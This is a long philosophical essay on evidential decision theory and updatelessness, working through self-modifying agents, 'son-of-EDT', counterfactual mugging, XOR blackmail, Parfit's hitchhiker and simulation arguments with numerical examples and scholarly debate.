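Finnveden makes two assumptions. The first, which he calls "no prediction", is that Alice's choice gives no evidence about anything Bob observes, apart from his own choice and its effects. This excludes predictors, and also the warder and the postal worker. The second is that choices are correlated only because the agents think they may be running similar algorithms.

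In his main example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which either can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor is either a program that always keeps its money or one he calls UEDT. Alice's UEDT uses her prior to calculate her expected utility given that it pays and given that it doesn't, then does whichever is better. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose UEDT, and that their two UEDTs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or either successor will do.

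Once deployed, Alice's UEDT would value paying at about −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and keeping its money at about $0, so it would pay. But if c is Alice's credence that Bob's UEDT pays, she expects to receive 0.5 × 10c = 5c dollars whichever program she deploys. She therefore expects a total of 5c − 1 dollars from deploying UEDT and 5c dollars from deploying the program that keeps its money, so she deploys the latter.

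UEDT is right about its own correlation with Bob's program, but that correlation is of no use to Alice, because the choice she is making is not correlated with his program. The general argument for binding assumed that acts of binding rank in the same order as the policies themselves. Alice's case shows that this assumption holds only if binding oneself to a policy is at least as strong evidence about the world as having the policy.

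If Alice's choice of successor had been evidence about Bob's, she might have wanted a successor that pays. If deploying one raises by d her credence that Bob's successor will pay, deploying it is worth 10d − 1, so she does so when d is above 0.1. Her successor then pays even if it has since changed so much that its own choice is no longer evidence about Bob's.

When an ordinary EDT agent learns new evidence e, it both conditions its credences on e and starts counting what its present choice is evidence for, rather than what its earlier choice was evidence for. Finnveden separates these two changes, which gives four possible quantities.

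| | What the parent's choice is evidence for | What the later agent's choice is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| **Without evidence e** | EDT when it modifies itself | UEDT |
| **Given evidence e** | Son-of-EDT | EDT that has not modified itself |

Son-of-EDT therefore differs from UEDT, which Finnveden regards as the most natural reading of "updateless EDT". He offers the two-program example as a reason to expect this difference in general, not as a proof. He notes, however, that if the agents can see each other's successors, Alice would do much better to deploy UEDT, because Bob's program could respond to it.

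### Whom the successor helps

So far the correlations have been equally strong in both directions. When they are not, it matters whether son-of-EDT should help the agents its parent's choice was evidence about, or the agents whose choices were evidence about its parent's choice.

Such asymmetries can arise without anyone making a mistake. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before choosing, each learns what that neighbour did. (A random report to one of them starts the process, and this example sets aside the no-prediction assumption.) Each then knows a lot about their right-hand neighbour's choice and little about their left-hand neighbour's, so their own choice is evidence mainly about the neighbour on their left.

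He then asks what such agents should do, using an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the other two. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, with d = 0.5 in each case and 0 in the opposite direction. If Alice pays Bob, this is evidence that Bob will pay Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice, so she loses $1. If she pays Carol, the analogous act for Bob is to pay Alice. Paying Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice, so she does it.

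Alice thus helps the agent who sees its own choice as evidence about hers. She expects help from Bob, whose only reason to help her is that her choice is evidence about his. Finnveden thinks this works only if the agents form a closed circle (two are enough) or perhaps an endless line.

Which act counts as analogous depends on an agent's reasons. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who hopes to establish the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reason is to gain at the others' expense, so the corresponding rule for another player, Dana, exempts Dana. Similarly, an agent that cooperates because of an argument about correlated choices learns little about agents that reject the argument. A parent that wants its successor to cooperate for such reasons should expect cooperation in return only from agents that might reason the same way.

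### Why the successor looks for evidence

When the parent modifies itself, it may not know whose choices bear on its own, but it can leave its successor to find out. Finnveden adds three buttons to the circle, each costing $0.10 to press. Button *a* reveals whether Alice's choice settles Bob's completely or has no bearing on it, and Alice gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Button *b* does the same for Bob's choice and Carol's, and button *c* for Carol's choice and Alice's. The three facts are independent. Each agent commits in advance to a full policy for pressing buttons and sending money.

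| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without pressing anything | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Press *a*; pay Carol if Alice's choice bears on Bob's | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Press *c*; pay Carol if Carol's choice bears on Alice's | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Pressing *a* saves Alice money when her choice has no bearing on Bob's. But if Bob follows the analogous policy, he presses *b* and pays only if his choice bears on Carol's. Alice therefore gets her $3 only if her choice bears on Bob's and his bears on Carol's, which has a one in four chance of being true.

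Pressing *c* saves her just as much. The analogous policy for Bob is to press *a* and pay Alice if her choice bears on his. Whenever she can count on Bob to follow the same policy, he finds the result that makes him pay. So she does best to investigate who could have a reason to help others because of her choice, and she has no separate interest in whose choices hers is evidence about. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him.

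Applied to self-modification, the argument implies that the parent wants its successor to investigate which agents' choices were evidence about the parent's, and to change whom it helps accordingly. If each agent's choice is equally strong evidence about the other's, this means investigating which agents the parent was correlated with.

An EDT agent that cannot bind its later self has less use for evidence about its correlations. If pressing a button reveals only whether Carol's choice is correlated with Alice's choice today, Alice will have no reason to act on the result tomorrow. If it reveals only whether Carol's choice will be correlated with Alice's choice tomorrow, Alice has no reason to press it today. Finnveden expects her to press it only if she would learn about both of her choices, or about different agents with the same values.

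### Evidence that the successor should not use

The postal worker's report was also evidence, and the players would have been better off without it. To distinguish harmful from useful evidence, Finnveden considers how Carol's credences about Alice change when one conditions them on a fact e. Let x and y be two acts open to Carol, and let x′ be Alice's act analogous to x. If Carol's choice is no evidence about e, then

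Σ P(e) × [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)] = P(x′ | x) − P(x′ | y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of e. A particular result may raise or lower the correlation, but on average it stays the same. The buttons satisfy this condition, since a correlation of 0.5 becomes 1 half the time and 0 half the time.

Now let e be Alice's own choice. Conditional on e, both probabilities in the brackets are 1 if she chose x′ and 0 if she did not, so their difference is always 0. Learning her choice therefore removes the correlation, whichever choice she made. Finnveden guesses that, without prediction, the successor can safely use any evidence except the parent's choice and its effects when it estimates the parent's correlations.

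A parent may also want its successor to keep to an arrangement after learning who benefits. Finnveden supposes that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and that both would gain in expectation if whoever became powerful helped the other. Once Alice learns that she alone has gained power, she no longer gains from the arrangement. But if her parent had committed her to it beforehand, she would keep to it even after learning this. Finnveden thinks such a successor should not be hard to build, but he knows of no neat algorithm for it.

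### A constructed example with three agents

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Helping someone lowers the helper's utility by 1 unit. The parent's choice was correlated with exactly one of two parties, B and C, and if the parent commits its successor to helping that party, it can expect a return worth 3 units. The parent assigns probability 0.7 to the party being B and 0.3 to it being C. Correlations are symmetric.

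Without further evidence, the successor has four options:

- help B alone, worth 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1;
- help C alone, worth 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1;
- help both, worth 3 − 2 = 1;
- help neither, worth 0.

The successor should help B alone. If a test will show which party it is, the successor can help the right one for certain, which is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the test is worth up to 2 − 1.1 = 0.9.

Suppose the test identifies C, and the agent also learns that its choices are now correlated with those of a fourth party, D, and no longer with C's. D would return 3 on the same terms. The parent's choice was not correlated with D's. Three agents given this evidence would act differently. The last column gives the value of their acts, calculated from the parent's correlations and the test result.

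| Agent | Whom it helps | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| EDT agent that has not modified itself | D | −1 |
| Son-of-EDT | C | 2 |
| Fully updateless agent | C and D | 1 |

The unmodified EDT agent expects 3 from D and no longer has a reason to help C. Son-of-EDT helps C. It ignores D because whether D helps is independent of the parent's choice, which makes helping D a pure loss to the parent.

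The fully updateless agent's policy covers both its earlier and present choices, so having that policy can be evidence about both parties. The agent helps both if its original prior gives each exchange enough weight. Since that prior excludes what the parent knew, the agent might also help parties that the parent had already ruled out.

### When estimates converge

If two agents start with the same beliefs and opportunities, their search for evidence is much less puzzling than in the circle. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A test will show whether the correlation between them is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.70 if it is 0.1.

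Let p be their shared credence that the correlation is 0.5, and k the cost of the test. Then

EU(test, and pay only if the correlation is 0.5) = 0.5p − k

EU(pay without testing) = 0.5p − 0.7(1 − p).

If p = 0.5, paying without testing is worth −$0.10, so each would do nothing if there were no test, and would spend up to $0.25 on one. If p = 0.8, paying without testing is worth $0.26, and each would spend up to $0.14 on a test. Whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, a cheap enough test is worth taking.

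The agents can also start with different credences, as long as they would accept the same test. If Alice's credence in the higher correlation is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.5, the plan is worth $0.05 − k to her and $0.25 − k to him. Both gain if the test costs less than 5 cents. If it costs between 5 and 25 cents, only Bob gains, and Finnveden suspects that their decisions to test would then no longer be analogous.

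Different priors also allow Alice and Bob to bet on the test result. Suppose Alice still pays if the test shows the higher correlation, but Bob pays if it shows the lower one. Before subtracting the cost of the test, Alice values this at 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = $0.17, up from $0.05, while Bob still values it at $0.25. With suitable numbers, both would prefer the bet, even though Bob pays exactly when the correlation is weak. Finnveden suspects such a bet requires different priors, since agents with a common prior should not keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions.

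### Estimates with nothing to converge on

The tests in these examples settle how strong a correlation is. A test can reveal whether Bob runs a program like Alice's, but it is less clear that anything settles how much evidence her choice should give her about his, given all the facts about both programs.

A correlation is hard to test because it is a difference between two conditional probabilities, and only one of the conditions comes true. Suppose two advisers tell an agent that C will help with probability 0.9 if the agent helps. If the agent doesn't help, the first adviser puts the probability at 0.3 and the second at 0.8, so their estimates of the correlation are 0.6 and 0.1. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and C's help raises it by 3, the first adviser values helping at 0.8 and the second at −0.7. If the agent helps, C's response tests only the 0.9 forecast, on which the advisers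 agree.

Repeated experience may not resolve the disagreement. An agent that thinks a commitment would put others off will not make it, so it never finds out whether they would have responded well. Critics of the idea that agents will naturally discover their "true" correlations therefore argue that estimates of these correlations are partly subjective. Two agents could agree about every fact either can check and still differ in how they reason about choices they never make.

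Two EDT parents in the same position could therefore build successors that help different parties, and further evidence might not remove this difference. In the constructed example, the test that identified C would be impossible if "correlated with the parent" meant only what the parent believed. The parent would have to specify a way of estimating correlations, and its choice would partly determine whom the successor helps. Finnveden allows for something like this when he suggests that a button might reveal what Alice would conclude on reflection, though he expects ordinary probability theory to have trouble with this case. He also notes that if correlations are just credences, there is less reason to expect Alice's estimate of her bearing on Bob to match Bob's estimate of his bearing on her.

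One possible remedy is to compare estimation methods by their record on questions with checkable answers and use the best one. This relies on success with those questions carrying over to conditional forecasts that no one can check. The remedy is also limited because, as the warder's visit illustrates, an agent that improves its methods by studying the other party's program for long enough may discover what the other party will do, and its own choice will then give it no further evidence about that.

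### Is "son of EDT" an explanation?

Some decision theorists find describing a rule as the "son" of another unsatisfying. They find such descriptions opaque, because one has to work out what the parent would turn itself into and then what the result would do. They also find the rules unmotivated, because anyone with a good independent reason to favour a rule would describe it directly, and a reason to favour EDT is not obviously a reason to favour whatever EDT would replace itself with.

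Son-of-EDT is open to the first complaint. Finnveden says it should help according to its parent's correlations, but he is not sure exactly which algorithm would do this.

A reply to the second is that anyone who trusts EDT to make decisions should also trust its decision about what to become. On this view, working out in advance how the successor will behave is no more necessary than working out every other decision the agent will make. And if EDT's decisions are not trustworthy, an agent that follows it is in trouble whether or not it rewrites itself.

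This reply gives someone who already accepts EDT a reason to accept its successor, but it does not make the successor's behaviour easier to predict. It also applies no matter when the agent chooses its successor. For example, an EDT agent that rewrites itself after receiving the termite letter will choose a successor that pays.

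## Facts known before the modification: where the pressure stops

An EDT agent compares possible successors using everything it knows at the time, such as the fact that the termite letter has arrived. This is the main reason to think that the pressure on it to modify itself stops short of full updatelessness.

### The argument for stopping

Suppose an EDT agent rewrites itself at time t. Write EUₜ for expected utility by its credences at t, πₜ for the policy that is best by those credences, and π₀ for the policy that is best by some earlier prior. Then, by definition,

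EUₜ(πₜ) ≥ EUₜ(π₀).

If binding doesn't itself reduce utility and provides no evidence beyond what the chosen policy provides, the agent never prefers a successor that follows π₀ to one that follows πₜ. It strictly prefers the successor that follows πₜ whenever something it learned before t makes π₀ look worse than πₜ.

In a numerical example of this, a perfect predictor plays counterfactual mugging with the agent twice, using one coin that she tossed on Sunday and another that she will toss on Tuesday. On Monday the agent already knows that the Sunday coin landed tails, though the predictor won't ask for the $100 until Wednesday. The rules the agent could adopt have the following values, calculated from its credences on Monday.

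| Rule in force from Monday | Sunday coin | Tuesday coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, unchanged | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless from the time of modification | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Fully updateless | −$100 | $4,950 | $4,850 |

If all three are free, the agent becomes updateless from Monday. On Saturday it would gladly have committed to paying on both coins, but that doesn't affect the figures on Monday.

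Stastny concludes that becoming the son of one's present decision theory is a fairly unproblematic way to become updateless but cannot justify ignoring any fact one starts out knowing. This matters because Stastny wants a reason that could persuade someone who was not updateless from the start. Roughly, an updateless act looks bad given what the agent now knows, so it needs a justification that does not already assume updatelessness.

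The facts an agent starts out knowing are a significant exception. Anthony DiGiovanni points out in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that an agent can learn about the world from its own circumstances. If agents of its kind would be in those circumstances more often in one possible world than in another, being in them is evidence for the first world. An agent that rewrites itself today already has a great deal of such evidence, and a successor that is updateless from today will keep using all of it.

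### Agents born into a problem

DiGiovanni holds that an agent born into a problem has no reason to act as though it were still in the earlier position. He argues that an agent that has bound itself has only one act available, while an agent that never did so still has a choice to make. In counterfactual mugging, the unbound agent's options are now worth −$100 and $0.

One objection is that this is inconsistent over time. The objector says that an agent that trusts its updated credences should be willing to act on them whether or not it had an earlier chance to commit itself, and that it doesn't trust them if it would have chosen to bind itself to ignore them.

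DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes, as EDT does not, that an agent's act must be the best of all the acts it would have had without the commitment. EDT compares only the acts still available. An agent can therefore commit to paying, see tails and hand over the $100, believing throughout that the payment gains it nothing in the world it is in.

He accepts that an unbound EDT agent therefore pays in XOR blackmail, and he does not think that this refutes EDT.

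He cites Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality" (2015) as a precedent. On this view, what it is rational for a person to do now depends on her present state of mind, and she has no separate obligation to act in line with what she planned or wanted at other times.

This defence shows that EDT can recommend binding oneself in advance and refusing to pay afterwards without contradicting itself. It won't persuade a critic who thinks an agent born into the problem should pay, because it assumes the agent should use its present credences. The critic needs an argument for using earlier ones.

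### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do at the start

Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which he called "committal" in a 2009 draft, is a rule that does use older credences. Under this rule, the value of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where iu is the agent's initial utility function. In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in the world w conditional on its acting in accordance with CS. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the present problem. It need not have made a plan, bound itself or had any willpower. If its initial credence in heads was 0.5, the evidential version tells it to pay in counterfactual mugging even if it was born into the problem.

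The rule still lets the agent act on what it has learned. Its current credences are part of the decision problem, so a strategy can assign one act to an agent that expects rain and another to one that does not. The rule uses the initial credences only to rank the strategies.

What the rule recommends depends on the meaning of "initial credences", for which Meacham offers three readings:

- the credences the agent actually had first;
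- its "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence whatsoever, which objective Bayesians think are the same for everyone and subjective Bayesians think can differ;
- the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Suppose an agent comes into existence on Wednesday already certain that Tuesday's coin landed tails. Its actual first credence in heads is 0, so on the first reading a strategy of paying is worth −$100 and the agent refuses, as it would under EDT. On the second reading, if its ur-prior for heads is 0.5, paying is worth $4,950 and the agent pays. On the third reading, the answer depends on whether the agent's "situation" includes knowing about the coin. So even a rule that looks back to the beginning is fully updateless only if "the beginning" means a state the agent may never have been in.

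Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. He thinks the worry is natural but hard to turn into a good objection. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes standard theory is correct. If it means what his own rule prescribes, an agent that follows the rule is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. If the question is why anyone should believe the rule, he answers that it arguably gives more intuitive results than standard theory in several cases.

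The first part of this reply shows that the objector has begged the question, but an EDT agent could say the same of Meacham. The agent evaluates adopting his rule as it would any other act, and once it has seen tails, following the rule in this problem costs it $100.

His appeal to cases is meant for someone comparing theories from outside. Even for that person, the cases don't settle whether an agent that knew the decisive fact from the start should disregard it. In transparent Newcomb, the baseball bets and Satan's apple, the agent starts out either without the decisive information or before it has made any of its choices, and at that point it already prefers the strategy his rule recommends.

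Meacham also admits that the rule has odd results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys her local bar but believes she would probably start drinking if she went there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go.

He gives a variant that uses the agent's current credences and utilities:

CoEU*(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)].

The outer sum runs over the initial credence functions that the agent might have had, each weighted by its current credence cr that it had them. This looks more acceptable to an agent that insists on its present point of view. But suppose an agent that has seen tails is 60% confident that its initial credence in heads was 0.5, and 40% confident that it was 0. The variant values a strategy of paying at

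0.6 × 4,950 + 0.4 × (−100) = $2,930,

so the agent pays. It has used its current credences only to estimate its old ones, and the world in which the coin landed heads still counts, even though the agent now gives it no credence. An EDT agent has no more reason to adopt this variant than the original rule.

### Choosing from a position that forgets

Some people who prefer EDT to CDT think an attractive version of EDT must include something like this rule. They think the agent should follow the policy it would have chosen if it had forgotten part of what it now knows.

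Their argument draws on a case due to Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he will give her $1,000 when they arrive. She cannot force him to pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying about it. Death would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she rescues him exactly when she judges that he will pay, then

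EU(policy of paying) = −0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,990

EU(policy of refusing) = −0.99 × 1,000,000 = −990,000.

The difference is $979,010, the same as in transparent Newcomb, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent. Once the traveller is safe in the city, he should keep his $1,000 under both EDT and CDT.

While still in the desert, the hitchhiker would happily wear a device that would injure him if he failed to pay. Learning to keep his word without one would be cheaper and more reliable. People persuaded by this conclude that he should pay when he gets to the city, as he would have wanted to commit himself to do.

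The obvious objection is that someone who knows exactly what each option pays should take the one that pays more. The reply is that one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem already goes against the spirit of this principle. One-boxers know that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it, yet they still take only the opaque box.

An EDT agent can agree with much of this and still refuse to pay if it first faces the problem after being rescued. The ability to keep commitments is valuable, and an EDT agent in the desert would acquire it if it could. But suppose the traveller was unconscious in the desert and learns only in the city that the driver rescued him because she judged from his character that he would pay. He never made a commitment, so the ability to keep one gives him no reason to pay.

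The EDT agent rejects the friend's advice only until the friend tells it what is in the box, so one-boxing sets no precedent for ignoring what one knows. The argument therefore supports acquiring the ability to commit, which EDT already recommends, but its last step requires assuming that the agent should ignore something it knows.

It is also unclear what the agent should forget. To find paying worthwhile in counterfactual mugging, an agent must know about the offer but not how the coin landed. In Nesov's version it learns both at once, so it never had the required credences. Going back to its childhood credences would remove its knowledge of the offer and restore beliefs it has since rejected for good reasons. Someone therefore has to construct the required credences by deciding which facts to keep and which to remove. Even people sympathetic to the approach admit that they do not know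 how to do this.

### Whether a correct theory must endorse its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use". They use this argument against CDT, which advises agents to adopt a different theory for future problems. They grant that revealing its own flaws is a point in such a theory's favour, but they do not consider it a strong candidate for the theory of rational choice. As far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems.

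EDT also fails this standard, since it implies that an agent that expects to face transparent Newcomb should stop updating. But the standard gives no reason to prefer full updatelessness to updatelessness from the time of modification. In fair problems, an agent that became updateless on Monday would not want to change again, because it still ranks policies by its Monday credences. The same is true of an agent that uses its Saturday credences, its ur-priors, or a foolish prior picked at random. Any rule that ranks policies by a fixed prior can meet the standard, so meeting it is no reason to choose one prior over another.

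The demand for self-endorsement therefore supports only the modification that an EDT agent would have made anyway. To persuade an agent born into the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that a rule that doesn't endorse itself was never rational, so the agent ought to act on a stable rule even though doing so violates its present one. An agent that accepts EDT rejects that claim.

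They think their arguments are strong because FDT agents end up with more utility. They suggest that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. An EDT parent would be glad to hear this about a daughter who had yet to meet any predictors. But if the parent knew that she was already facing the predictor in counterfactual mugging and that the coin had landed tails, hearing that she followed EDT would be $100 better.

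A more general reply is that it can be rational to adopt a rule even if the rule itself isn't rational. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe "alphabetical decision theory", in which an agent chooses whichever act comes first alphabetically. If a reliable predictor gave a large enough reward only to agents who followed this rule, an EDT agent that could adopt it in advance would do so, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good guide to action.

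They answer that this predictor is unfair because she rewards a way of making decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take. Schwarz does not accept the distinction. He thinks Newcomb's predictor favours people disposed to take one box, just as the demon in his own example favours people disposed to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude that demon too, because he rewards people in one problem for what they would do in another.

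The reply does not depend on who is right about fairness. Schwarz describes how one might get from the value of binding to a new theory of rational choice. One first proposes that people turn themselves into agents that blindly make whatever choices successful agents make. One then drops "blindly" and says that people should choose those acts deliberately, because successful agents are disposed to choose them. He places both FDT and Meacham's theory in this family of theories.

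An EDT agent can accept the original proposal and reject what comes after it. Its reason to make itself into something that will pay does not imply that paying will be rational for an agent that is still free to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a procedure "rational" if it advises its own replacement, whereas Joyce and some other causal decision theorists are willing to do so. This is partly a dispute about the word, since both sides agree on which contracts an agent should sign and when. They disagree about what the agent should do only in cases where it has signed no contract.

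### Updateless choice as a basic norm

Someone might accept updatelessness as a basic principle, without deriving it from anything else, and hold that one's acts should belong to the policy that is best by some prior. DiGiovanni calls this "Normative Updatelessness". He sees no motivation for it in an agent that faces a decision and has not bound itself, because the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. He concedes that he cannot show the principle to be wrong to someone who finds it compelling in itself. But he says such a person has not given an argument against updating, because the principle simply states that one should not act as an updating agent would.

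In the mechanical blackmail case, an agent that follows the principle can knowingly take a large loss. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly starts her program against 0.09% of the agents that would refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a policy of refusing then costs $900 on average. A policy of paying costs $1,000, because the blackmailer always targets payers. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when the program is already running and the agent knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, and it loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay.

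An EDT agent would accept the same gamble beforehand, because binding itself to refuse would save it $100 on average. If it were later unlucky enough to face the program, it would refuse because it was bound, whereas an EDT agent that had never bound itself would pay. The basic norm tells even the unbound agent to refuse and lose the million, though that agent expects no benefit from refusing.

Stastny considers someone who arrives at the norm by elimination. This person rejects CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, perhaps rejects EDT because it recommends paying in XOR blackmail, and then notices that under the remaining theories, an agent born into a counterfactual mugging about a mathematical fact refuses to pay. But whether refusing counts as losing depends on one's point of view. Someone who already knows the relevant digit of π knows that there is no possible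 world in which she gets the reward, and might naturally say that she wins by keeping her money. Stastny thinks that giving weight to an impossible world needs its own justification, and that the case for updatelessness gets most of its force from paradoxes about how an agent should update on its own existence and position.

A commenter under Stastny's post tries to supply the missing justification by imagining a negotiation among three agents. O knows that the hundredth digit of π is odd, a hypothetical agent E knows that it is even, and U does not know which it is. O would normally dismiss E as impossible. But U has to take E seriously, and O has reason to take U seriously, so the agreement can reflect E's interests through U.

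For an EDT agent, this works only if O can gain something from U, or if U is an earlier version of O that bound it to the agreement. An agent that has known the digit since it was created has no such earlier version. U's concern for E adds nothing to O's expected utility unless a separate agent like U exists and might reciprocate.

Someone who accepts the norm without argument still has to decide how to apply it. Stastny's open questions include which prior to use, how to state the theory formally, and how far to ignore mathematical facts as well as empirical ones.

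### Which prior to become updateless about

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, questions the argument for stopping in the comments under DiGiovanni's post. He considers an agent that expects its later self to act against its present preferences but to be better at working out the best act. Such an agent would not want to fix specific acts in advance, and would do better to make itself updateless. Dai expects this situation to be common, so most agents, at most times, will be descended from agents that made this change. He finds it strange that, if updating is correct, almost nobody will be doing it.

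DiGiovanni does not find it strange. Those agents' predecessors bound them not to update, and he had no such predecessor. Each of those agents would also use the prior its predecessor had at the time of the modification, so the process does not select against using evidence an agent acquired before becoming updateless.

Dai then describes a person who is unsure whether becoming updateless is a good idea. She resolves to wait until she has solved the relevant philosophical problems and, if she is convinced, to become updateless using the prior she has today instead of the one she will have by then. She might then think that she would have made the same resolution at 15, using the prior she had at that age, if she had known about the idea, and that her not doing so was a mistake or historical accident she can now correct. Dai asks why she should not act as if she had made the earlier resolution.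 She could apply the same reasoning to priors she had before she was 15.

DiGiovanni doubts that even the resolution she actually made would always achieve its purpose. If she made it to keep cooperating with agents who now share her evidence, her later choice may no longer be correlated with theirs. If she never made a resolution, he says this is a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor. To show that it is a mistake from her present point of view, one would have to argue that what she has learned since is not really information.

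If the person follows EDT, we can answer Dai's question with the two-coin calculation. Suppose that a predictor's coin landed tails when she was 20, and that the predictor will ask her for $100 next year. Acting on a resolution she might have made at 15 would cost her $100 and gain her nothing in any world she still thinks possible. A resolution she makes today is different only if it binds her, in which case she has in effect modified herself today, and her successor will use today's credences. If it is only an intention, she will have the same reason to abandon it for any coin that lands tails in the meantime.

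Dai agrees that the answer would be obvious for an agent running a decision theory, but he argues that people are not running one. He describes a person's conscious mind as having no well-defined algorithm or utility function and being guided by ideas, including philosophical ones. A good enough argument might therefore lead a person to adopt an older prior, and Dai does not know what philosophers will eventually conclude about which one she should use. DiGiovanni replies that he "absolutely" agrees and sees no conflict with his own view. Dai's doubt gives an agent that already accepts EDT no reason to adopt a prior older than the one it has when it modifies itself. A person still deciding whether to accept EDT cannot use this answer, because it assumes EDT.

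## Acting like an updateless agent without self-modification

An EDT agent that has not modified itself to be updateless may still pay in counterfactual mugging. It might suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, or it might care about branches of reality in which the coin landed heads. Its choice can also depend on how it updates on evidence about who and where it is. The more often such considerations already lead it to follow the best policy, the less it gains from modifying itself.

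### When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

A predictor can find out what an agent would do by simulating it in detail. In counterfactual mugging, she needs a prediction only if the coin lands heads, because that is the only case in which she decides whether to give a reward. The simulation has to believe that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" might therefore be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads.

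Let s be its credence that it is the simulation. A simulated payment costs nothing and earns the real agent $10,000. If the agent wants the real agent to have money, whichever of the two it is itself, then

EU(pay | told "tails") = 10,000s − 100(1 − s)

EU(refuse | told "tails") = 0.

The coin is fair, and there is one simulation after heads and one real agent after tails, so a natural value for s is 0.5. Paying is then worth $4,950, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss. The agent pays whenever s is above 1/101, or about 1%. Hearing "tails" no longer tells the agent how the coin landed, so it can pay without ignoring anything it knows. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes that this changes the original story slightly, since the predictor is being dishonest with her simulation when she tells it "tails" after heads.

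The argument also works for CDT, because a simulated agent that pays causes the predictor to expect payment. Cooper and colleagues apply it to the ordinary Newcomb problem, where a CDT agent with a credence of 0.5 that it is the simulation values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing. They also suggest that the predictor might not need to run a literal simulation. If an agent is sure that something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as a copy of itself.

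Whether the agent pays depends on its preferences. A simulation that cares only about itself and expects the predictor to switch it off gains nothing from $10,000 that goes to someone else. For such a selfish agent, paying is worth −100(1 − s), so it refuses.

### The termite letter as a possible simulation

In XOR blackmail, the predictor has to know how the owner would react to the letter whether or not the house has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and that the predictor always simulates the owner reading the letter and then sends a real one if her rule calls for it.

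An owner's credence that it is the simulation should depend on whether it pays. A refuser gets a real letter only if the house has termites, so in 99% of cases only the simulation reads a letter. An owner that refuses should therefore be almost certain that it is the simulation. An owner with a fixed credence of 0.5 would still pay, because refusing implies termites if it is real. Its expected loss would be $505,000 from refusing and $5,995 from paying.

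Someone reads the letter in every possible case, real or simulated, so the owner may conclude that reading it rules nothing out. Its credence in termites then stays at 1% whatever it does. The expected loss is $10,990 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses, the same as for the two policies before any letter arrives, so the owner refuses. Another way of updating gives the opposite answer, so the argument is less secure here than in counterfactual mugging.

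Stastny finds the whole approach "pretty hairy" and raises several difficulties. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, especially for very large agents such as superintelligences, so a predictor may use a coarse one. A coarse simulation would probably give different outputs from the original. An agent that could tell how detailed its own reasoning was might then conclude that it was not the simulation, which would lower s.

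The predictor could also change the simulation's goals. If the real agent wants as many paperclips as possible, the predictor could simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but wants staplers, and still learn what the reasoning leads to. Neither agent then cares about benefiting the other. Stastny thinks this is mainly a problem for CDT. An EDT agent can at least treat its own payment as evidence that the stapler version pays, though this helps only if such a simulation exists and its payment leads to more paperclips.

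It is also unclear whether the argument covers mathematical facts. If a certain digit of π is even, the predictor cannot simulate a world in which it is odd. She might fool a simulated agent into believing that the digit is odd, but not one that can calculate it.

### Caring about the other branches

An agent that is certain it is real may still care what happens in places where the coin landed heads, which some people think exist. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches of reality. If the universe is large enough, it may also contain distant planets where a similar predictor met a similar agent and the coin landed heads. Nesov's condition that the coin be deterministic excludes such branches, but not the distant planets.

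Let e be the agent's credence that there is one such heads branch for every tails branch, and v the value it places on a dollar there, relative to a dollar here. If its paying is conclusive evidence that the predictor in the other branch expected payment,

EU(pay | tails) = 10,000ev − 100,

so it pays if ev is above 0.01. An agent that gives such branches a credence of 10%, and values money there half as much as money here, expects to gain $400 by paying.

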